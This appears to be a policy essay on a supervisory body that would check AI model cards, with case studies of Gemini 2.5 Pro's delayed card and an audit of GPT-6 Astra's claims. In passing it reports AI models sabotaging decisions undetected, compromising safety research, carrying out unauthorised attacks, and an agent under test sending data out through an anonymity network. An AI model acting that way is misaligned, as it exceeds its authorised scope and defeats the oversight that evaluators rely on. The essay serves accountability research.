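# A supervisory body for AI model cards: mandate, powers and independence

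## What a model card says and what checking it involves

A model card is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes what the model is for, how the developer tested it, and what limits and risks remain. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies publish model cards when they release a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Customers, researchers and governments rely on these cards because the companies hold most of the evidence and outsiders often have little other information.

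AI companies write their own model cards. For years no public authority was responsible for checking them. Some authorities now do part of this work, but they differ widely in what they may ask and what they can enforce. A supervisory body for model cards would write guidelines for their contents and check whether companies follow them. The difficulty of this work depends on what the cards contain.

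### From model cards to system cards

The term "model card" comes from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by nine researchers, most of them at Google. They proposed that developers release each trained model with a record of one to two pages. They were concerned about models that make more errors for some groups of people than for others. Commercial face recognition, for example, had failed disproportionately on darker-skinned women, and the fault came to light only after the systems were in use. The proposed card therefore centred on test results for separate groups, by age, sex or skin type and by combinations of these. It had nine sections in all, including sections on the model's details, intended uses, test data, training data, ethical considerations and caveats. The researchers did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training techniques,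 and they accepted that details of the training data might be impossible to provide.

The term "system card" came a little later, from Meta. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022), in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, wanted a document that covers the several components of a product and how they interact, since the output of one model often feeds another. OpenAI adopted the name for GPT-4 in 2023 and described both the model and the "system-level mitigations" around it. tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that the GPT-5 product of August 2025 combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose between them, while OpenAI's main tests covered only some of these. A reader who wants to know how safe "GPT-5" is therefore has to find out which parts OpenAI tested.

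The documents have also grown much longer. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, runs to 319 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a 14-page model card and a separate 217-page safety and security report, as Mowshowitz notes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The companies also mix the terms "model card" and "system card". In the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one entry replaces "model card" with "system card", and another, four days later, refers to the "Opus 4.5 model card". "Model card" can therefore refer to both kinds of document except where the difference matters.

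Model documentation has grown longer without disclosing more on every subject. *AI System Disclosures*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, notes that Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source, but described the data for LLaMA 2 only as a new mix of publicly available sources. Meta was under no obligation to provide the same detail again.

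### Documents that sit beside the card

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. The model card reports where a particular model stands against the framework's thresholds. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also issues risk reports, which cover all its models at a given date and discuss its protections in depth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers readers to the August 2026 risk report for part of its reasoning, so a checker who had only the card would miss part of the argument.

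An evaluation report is narrower than a model card. It gives the method and results of one or more tests, and either the developer or an outside organisation may write it. A card usually summarises many such reports.

US state laws on frontier AI use the term "transparency report" for the document that a developer must publish when it releases a frontier model. Those laws have their own lists of required contents, and a company may meet the duty with its system card if the card covers the list. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) warns the law firm's clients that a company risks liability if its frameworks, transparency reports and submissions to regulators diverge from its securities filings, investor presentations and marketing. That liability could arise under the AI statutes and also under securities, fraud or consumer protection law. A supervisor can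 find some of these contradictions without privileged access, because both documents are public.

### Five kinds of claim

The September 2026 model card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is a useful example. Both names refer to the same model, one with stricter safeguards and the other with looser ones.

Some of the model card's statements are plain facts about the model: it produces only text, its knowledge ends in June 2026, and Anthropic trained it on a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data. An outsider can confirm the first in a minute, but confirming the last would require access to the company's records.

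Test scores make up much of the rest. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts. Repeating such a test requires the questions, the scoring method and the exact version of the model. The version is an obstacle here because Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier "helpful-only" variant, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests and is not available to the public. Readers also tend to infer more from a score than it supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives policymakers a method for working out which claims about a model the evidence supports.

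Model cards describe the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Anthropic lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, access controls, a bug bounty and security against theft of the model. It is easier to check that these exist than to establish how well they work. For example, the company said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way round the safeguards), but how reassuring that is depends on how thorough the search was.

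Model cards also contain risk judgements. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts a team would need to make a novel one. It held that view "with some uncertainty", and the evidence was mixed. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, while a third scored it at zero. There is no formula for turning such ratings into a verdict. Other developers word their verdicts even more loosely. According to Mowshowitz, Google said in the Gemini 4 Argon card that it could not rule out various thresholds.

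Last, a card describes the company's own process. Anthropic writes that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that input from external testers contributes to its launch decisions. To confirm that the input contributes, a checker would need to see who received the testers' findings, when, and what changed as a result.

### Four depths of checking

A supervisor can examine a card at four depths, and each calls for different evidence.

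| Check | What the supervisor asks | Example of a failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is there a card, and did it appear on time? | A company releases a model and publishes no card | The dates of release and publication |
| Completeness | Does the card cover every required item? | The card has coding scores but nothing on known limitations | The card and a list of required contents |
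| Accuracy | Are the statements true? | The company denies having trained on a test's questions, but its records show that it did | Access to the model, the test set-up and internal records |
| Adequacy | Is the safety it describes good enough? | The company truthfully reports a filter that still lets through one dangerous request in ten | A standard for acceptable risk, and experts able to apply it |

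The best statistics on how many models have cards, and how complete those cards are, come from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111, fewer than half. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% on limitations, 15.4% on evaluation and 2.0% on environmental impact. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models were more complete, and 39.0% of them had a section on limitations.

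In the study, automated model-building tools had written about 85% of the environmental sections, using a standard text. A required section can therefore be filled in on thousands of cards without any developer thinking about it, which is a problem for anyone who plans to check completeness by machine.

More recent research also finds that most model cards omit limitations. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers some 97,900 models and reports technical limitations for 16.7% and a safety risk assessment for 9.8%. It reports no entries for intended use, probably because the software did not recognise them, since Liang and colleagues found and analysed many sections on uses. The studies differ even more on evaluation. In a sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90%, whereas Liang and colleagues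 found an evaluation section in about one card in six. The studies used different samples and different rules for deciding whether a card covers a topic. A regulator and a company will disagree in the same way if a guideline names a topic without saying what an acceptable entry looks like.

Accuracy is harder to check, so several researchers have first examined whether a reader could verify the claims at all. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a public programme that runs language models through standard tests. Each claim was graded on a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Only 38.1% of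 the claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and the rest were in between. Safety claims scored worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

These figures don't show how many claims are true, since an unsubstantiated claim may be true and a well-documented one may be false. Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% around the main result, which is about as wide as it would be if all 412 claims were independent. Claims from the same card probably share its strengths and faults, so the real uncertainty is likely to be larger. The sample also consists mostly of ordinary Hugging Face cards and test reports, and long system cards from frontier developers could do better or worse.

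A smaller study from the same conference comes closer to those developers. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury took 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and tried to validate them using only the information released with them. Of these claims, 21% were directly verifiable, though the percentage is rough because the sample is small. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the setting in which the developer ran the test. A good guideline could remove the first two obstacles, but removing the third requires a power to demand access.

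Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian review of a single frontier card, reached a similar result. It found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest scores, because these depend on internal test frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to the public. The reviewers also objected that Anthropic put a reassuring headline over the UK AI Safety Institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Checking each sentence separately would miss this kind of problem. The reviewers saw comparable problems in documents from OpenAI and Google, and rated Anthropic's as more informative than its competitors' in some respects.

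Even an expert cannot detect some errors by reading a model card. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 carried a correction. The company had stated that it trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, when it had also trained on the public test portion. It replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that it had not used in training. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but the public learned of the mistake because the company announced it. A supervisor would need the training records to find such errors itself. The AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for audits of AI companies, are based on the idea that confidence in an outside check should depend on this kind of access.

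Adequacy is a different problem, because even complete access does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic said in its Mythos 5.1 card that the model did not cross its threshold for automated research, partly because the company saw no sustained doubling of its own pace of AI progress attributable to AI. By November 2026 the outside testing organisation METR had estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Mowshowitz argued in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not confidently maintain that the next model stayed below the threshold. METR's figure concerned a different internal model, which he considered close enough in capability. Part of this dispute is about accuracy, and better measurement could resolve it. The other part is about whether a doubling is the right threshold. Anthropic chose that threshold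 itself, and a supervisor confined to checking accuracy would have to accept it.

### Mandate, powers and independence

The idea of public supervision is older than most of these documents. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, called for processes to set safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what developers are doing, and mechanisms to ensure compliance. They thought industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and discussed both supervisory authorities with enforcement powers and licences for frontier models.

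An institution's ability to carry out any of the four checks depends on its mandate, powers and independence. The same three criteria can be applied to an AI office, an auditors' regulator or a medicines agency.

A supervisory body's mandate sets out what the law requires it to do, and for which companies and models. It also determines how deeply the body may check. An office whose task is to confirm that companies publish their reports has no authority to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Vague mandates also cause problems. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes a "specification gap" in rules on training data, where the disclosures a policy requires are not the ones that would serve its stated goal.

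The body's powers are what it can compel, whether documents, access to a model, new tests, corrections, fines or withdrawal from the market. The public card is only a small part of what a supervisor might want to obtain. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers send governments their system and model cards, together with unpublished material on training techniques, current and upcoming training runs, and how people use the models. Test results, incidents and protective measures would also go to independent experts and other participating developers, while commercially sensitive details of development would go only to government. A government body that receives all this must be able to keep it secret, understand it and act on it, which requires staff and legal authority. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that governments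 would have to build up these abilities, and suggested that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports in their own field.

Independence means freedom from political direction and from control by the companies under examination. It can be judged by who funds the body, who appoints its leaders, who can remove them, and where its staff work before and after. The same concern applies to any outside evaluator whose work a supervisor relies on. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing AI evaluation reports, found that most omit the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model. A supervisor could require all three in any report that a developer cites in its card.

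## Gemini 2.5 Pro: a promised card and no supervisor

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said beat rival models on common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card that day, although it had promised governments such reports three times since 2023. The dispute that followed lasted five months, and much of it was about whether and when Google had published a card. Those ought to be the easiest things to check, but the promises were voluntary and nobody had the job of interpreting them.

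### What Google had promised

In July 2023 seven US companies, including Google, made a set of commitments to the Biden administration. The sixth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" were in scope. The reports "should include" the safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on society such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

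Google made a similar promise that October, when it agreed to follow a voluntary code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. In May 2024 it joined fifteen other companies in a third set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies committed to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also agreed to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. They could withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

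The White House and Seoul texts contain no deadline for a report and no procedure for complaints. PBS noted in 2023 that the White House pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called the pledges a first step, to be followed by laws, oversight and enforcement.

### From the release to the open letter

Google first labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". Within days it opened the model to all free users of its Gemini service, writing on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap", as TIME later reported. On 2 April a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, explained the missing card to the news site TechCrunch.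 She said the purpose of an experimental release was to offer a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that the card would come with the production launch.

Google published a first card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gave benchmark scores, intended uses, some general limitations and five automated safety scores relative to an older model. Google listed tests under its safety framework among the evaluations it had run, but published no results from them and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon".

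Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the documentation "meager". He suggested that Google had either released the model before it finished testing, or finished testing and withheld the results until a fuller launch. Readers could not tell from the card which was true. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*).

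A 17-page version followed on 28 April. Google revised it again on 9 May, and the updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has the results that the first card lacked. The model reached none of Google's critical capability levels, the points at which the company thinks a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection. But it passed an early-warning threshold for cyberattacks. On a new set of hacking tasks, it solved 6 of 8 easy ones, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, and Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months. The public had been using the model for at least a month before Google published these results.

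The May card also weakens the explanation that the first release was only experimental. Google states in a footnote that the model it called "Preview" in the first card was the experimental version of 25 March. The model it documented in April was therefore the same one it had released in March without a card.

By late June Google had published *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a longer technical report on the whole family of models. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* that none of Google's reports up to then had named the outside testers or disclosed whether any government had taken part.

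On 29 August the group's British branch, PauseAI UK, published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. The letter, signed by 60 UK parliamentarians, accused Google of a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments (PauseAI UK, 2025). According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), it demanded that Google define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable, and name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, with the dates of their tests.

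Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the model. It also told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that the institute had received the model only after the release.

### Why nobody could settle it

Google and its critics disagreed first about what counts as a release. The White House text refers to "public releases" and the Seoul text to "deploying" a model, and neither defines its term. Google's first card was 22 days late if release means the day any member of the public could use the model, but early if it means the day the company declared a final version. A model can also keep the experimental label permanently. Google DeepMind's own list, *Model cards*, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, with a footnote saying that Google released it "as an experimental model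 only".

Even with an agreed definition, there would have been no breach, because the companies had never promised a report on the day of release. PauseAI accused Google of violating "the spirit" of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, and of "explicitly" violating the commitment to explain the role of outsiders. The second charge was strong in April, when Google was refusing to answer reporters' questions about outside testers. It was weaker after Google named testers in August, because only the delay was left to complain about and the Seoul text sets no time limit. Google had not promised to give the British institute early access either. The Seoul text mentions results from external evaluators and home governments "as appropriate", and defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States.

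The critics had a stronger case about the card's contents. The White House text calls for the results of adversarial testing, or red teaming, and Google stated in its April card that the safety scores did not come from red teaming. But the text uses the word "should", and a company could argue that general statements about low violation rates were enough.

A determined lawyer might have argued that the model fell outside the White House scope, because the text gives no method for deciding when a model is "overall" more powerful. On Google's own figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro led on many tests but scored 63.8% on a set of software engineering tasks where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.3%, and 52.9% on a factual test where OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5%. Google did not use this defence, and its marketing would have made it awkward.

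An authority with a mandate could have ruled on each of these points in a few pages, and other companies would then have known what to do. The parliamentarians had no such authority to turn to, so they sent their complaint about the organisation to its chief executive.

### Other late and missing cards

OpenAI and Meta had comparable lapses in 2025. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one and drew similar criticism.

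OpenAI announced in April that it would publish no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" and that o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the 2023 wording well. But Kahn and Nolan noted that OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose tests had shown some risk, though below the company's limit for release. Without a report, outsiders could not know whether the newer model had crossed that limit. Letting developers decide which of their models count as frontier models also lets them decide which ones need a card.

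It is hard to tell when xAI published a model card for Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. TIME reported at the end of August that the company had yet to publish any safety report, but xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. The reporter may have missed it, or xAI may have put it online some time after that date. Google's list of cards has a similar weakness, since it shows only the latest update for each model. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025 and does not show the versions from April and May. A supervisor that received every card directly, and kept each version with the date it arrived, would remove this uncertainty with little effort.

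Companies had also been slow to keep an earlier promise. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four large developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### The case for voluntary disclosure

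Still, Google published a good deal that no US law required. The fuller Gemini card has results by level of difficulty, descriptions of the tests and some unflattering detail. In one test of whether a model could sabotage a decision without being caught, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded about 45% of the time, which Google described as similar to human performance. Google also filed 28 pages of answers to an OECD transparency questionnaire, including a description of when it might bring in external evaluators.

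Voluntary documents can also change quickly. Google published a card with no dangerous-capability results and, 12 days later, one with several pages of them. In the May update, it used METR's method to correct its score on a set of AI research tasks. It also replaced its automated safety tests with versions it considered better. A regulation that prescribed particular tests might have required Google to keep using the old ones.

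The replacement made the results harder for readers to interpret, because scores for the same model changed substantially. The reported improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro in safe instruction-following fell from 12.6% to 4.3%, while the reported reduction in unsafe text answers grew from 3.6% to 7.0%. Google warned that the new figures were not comparable with those in earlier cards, but it did not publish enough information for outsiders to work out how much of the change came from the tests.

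Google's timing also improved. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) dates both the card and the model's release to November 2025, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) came out the same month. Public criticism may have contributed, and so may the law, since the European Union and California had both adopted rules on frontier developers' safety documents by then. The dates alone are not enough to separate the two influences.

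### Scoring companies from the outside

With no supervisor in place, researchers and campaigners have tried to grade companies on what the companies publish. The simplest method is to count pages. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, counts eight pages on frontier risks and half a page on external evaluations in Google's 17-page card. It also lists another developer's 22-page technical report as having nothing on safety evaluations. Counting pages reveals an omission like that one, but it also gives companies credit for writing longer documents.

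The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more systematic. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about building a model, the model itself and its use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't reflect changes in developers' behaviour alone.

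*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. The raters took that standard from earlier work by one of them and his co-authors. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, which may be a more informative figure because at least one competitor has already committed to each of those practices.

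The gap between best practice and the median was widest in governance, where best practice scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. They also found commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification. Frameworks change often. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its own between May 2024 and April 2026.

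This kind of reading is good for finding missing topics, vague promises and changes over time, and a small team can do it without anyone's permission. It reveals little about accuracy. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework may not reflect what a company does, that they scored the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with careful practices and a terse document would score worse than one with a detailed document that its staff ignore. No score based on the Gemini cards could have revealed that the UK institute received the model only after its release, which Google disclosed when a reporter asked.

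## GPT-6 Astra: checking one model's published claims

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published its system card the same day, so there was no repeat of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro's missing card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is long and often candid, with results from inside and outside the company, examples of the model misbehaving, and a log of later corrections. It is much harder to check whether the card is accurate than whether it was published.

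### One test, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of abstract turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports two top scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It published both on the same day, for the same private set of games. The scores differ because ARC Prize used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next.

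In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote for itself. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and OpenAI's software condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The two headline scores also come from different settings for how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. At the "max" setting, it scored 62.7% and 98.6%, respectively.

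Both headline scores are accurate, but they are easy to misuse. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 99.9% in the passage that introduces the model, without naming the harness there. The figure then spread alongside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, but that 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the news site's own launch coverage made this comparison without a caveat. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI knew how much the harness mattered, because five weeks earlier its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol.

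The higher score is defensible, since customers can use these features and may care more about what the whole product can do. ARC Prize regards the harnesses as ways to answer two separate questions, and will label and report both results on its leaderboard. A guideline for model cards could likewise require the developer to name the harness, reasoning setting and model version beside every score, and to compare two models only under the same conditions. Where a test has a common set-up, the developer would have to report that result as well as its own.

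Attribution needs checking too. OpenAI's English launch post quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that Astra had surpassed "our human action-efficiency baseline" on 96% of levels. In the Japanese version of the quotation, the baseline is one that OpenAI set. This is probably a translation error, but it credits OpenAI with an outside organization's measurement.

The rules for scoring a test can matter as much as the harness. They determine, for example, whether a run in which the model took a forbidden shortcut counts as a failure, counts as a success or is left out of the total. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on one scoring rule, and a developer could truthfully quote any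 of the three.

Refusals cause a similar problem because evaluators score them differently. On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% of questions correctly, but OpenAI also reports a score of 90% that counts every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI's threshold for concern on this test is 80%, so the scoring method determines whether Astra crosses it. OpenAI uses the higher figure because a model that refuses may still know the answer. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refusals out of its calculation. Since each method is defensible, a guideline could require the raw counts of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, so that readers can apply any of them.

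### What supports the "Critical" designation

Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

A model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. The definition gives no number for "many", so a checker would have to ask how OpenAI applied the word.

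The simplest evidence is a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

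The more direct evidence comes from two long experiments. OpenAI's experts told Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the work but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system in less than 12 hours.

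Two targets are limited evidence for a conclusion about "many" systems, although benchmark results and outside tests also support it. Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group. OpenAI gives the same figures and adds that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on hardened systems, unless the two companies use "hardened" differently. A supervisor would need to see both sets of targets to find out.

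Some inconsistencies are visible without special access. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra had found several flaws in the operating system and combined them into one attack. Two days later, it wrote in the card that the model had found several flaws and used one to complete the attack. The accounts may describe different runs, and the difference hardly affects the designation. Still, a supervisor could email OpenAI to ask about it and expect an answer within a day.

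A supervisor should allow for companies overstating risks as well as understating them. Calling a model Critical brings obligations under OpenAI's framework, but it also advertises how capable the model is. A false alarm could lead governments and customers to spend money on the wrong defences.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tested a pre-release version of Astra and found that in simulations it carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. This finding bears mainly on OpenAI's claim that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The claim appears in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a list of the seven most important points about the launch. The overview does not mention the institute's tests, although the full card has a section on them. Both the claim and the finding can be true, since they come from different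 tests, but someone who reads only the overview would not know about the contrary evidence. A guideline could require a developer's summary to include any outside result that points against one of its main claims.

### AISI as an outside tester

Unlike most researchers, AISI can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because it is a trusted partner of the developers. This lets it measure what the underlying model can do. Its results therefore describe a version of the model that the public cannot use, and a developer that cites them should make clear that they do not measure the same thing as tests of the released version.

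The institute is independent of the companies but not of the government. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes the institute's work as building "scientific capability inside government" and identifies Jade Leung as both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The institute's access has depended on the developers' cooperation, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed.

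Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause incidents. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through an anonymity network, and the team traced it to an AI agent it was evaluating. In October the institute described changes to its security and the work that remained. A supervisor that wanted to repeat cyber tests would need facilities at least as good as AISI's, or have to rely on someone who had them.

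### A claim only the developer can measure

Anthropic claimed in its card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September 2026, that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's research speed. It had made a similar claim about Mythos 5.1. Outsiders cannot test this claim by using the model.

A checker would first have to find out what Anthropic means by research speed. It could refer to experiments completed, improvements in the models or the time needed to reach a given result, and these can grow at different rates. The company would also have to say which period it used as a baseline and how many months count as "sustained". The checker would then have to work out how much of the change AI tools caused. If a laboratory hires more people and buys more chips in the same year as it gets better AI tools, its records will show faster progress but not how much of it came from the tools.

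The records would still help an auditor, who could compare logs of experiments, allocations of computing power and staff numbers over time. The auditor could also ask researchers how long a recent project would have taken without AI, but their answers would be guesses. A better test would randomly assign similar tasks to staff with and without AI, but it would take up expensive researchers' time, and faster work on individual tasks would not necessarily mean faster progress for the whole company. METR's estimate of the acceleration is already close to a doubling, so a small change in method could put the result on either side of the threshold. A supervisor may be able to reliably confirm only that Anthropic wrote down a method in advance, followed it and reported the uncertainty.

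OpenAI has a similar problem, though it published a more concrete measure. It gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. OpenAI reports a score of 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, which it says is below its indicative threshold for high capability in AI self-improvement. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the bugs come from confidential research. With so few bugs, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. A supervisor with the right to enter the building and look at the 41 bugs could check this claim much faster than Anthropic's.

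### A procedure for checking a card

These examples suggest an order of work for a supervisor with reasonable access.

1. List the claims. The checker breaks the card into statements that are specific enough to be true or false. OpenAI's seven headline points contain many more than seven claims. The point about alignment alone asserts that Astra respects security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol, stays within its scope better, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation.

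2. Rank them by consequence. A mistake in the claim that Astra's safeguards are strong enough for release could cost far more than a mistake in a score for general health advice. The checker examines every claim in the top group and takes a random sample of the rest.

3. Request the evidence. For a test score this means the raw results, the exact version of the model, the instructions it received and the scoring software. For a judgement it means the documents that the decision-makers had in front of them. OpenAI describes part of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which informed its leaders' decision to launch. A supervisor would ask for the full report.

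4. Rerun a sample. The checker repeats some tests in the developer's set-up, to find out whether the reported number is right, and some in a common set-up, to find out how much the number depends on the developer's choices. The scoring software needs the same treatment. OpenAI replaced the grader of one public cyber test after finding that it misjudged the causes of flaws, and it changed the scoring of ExploitBench in a way that slightly raised the results.

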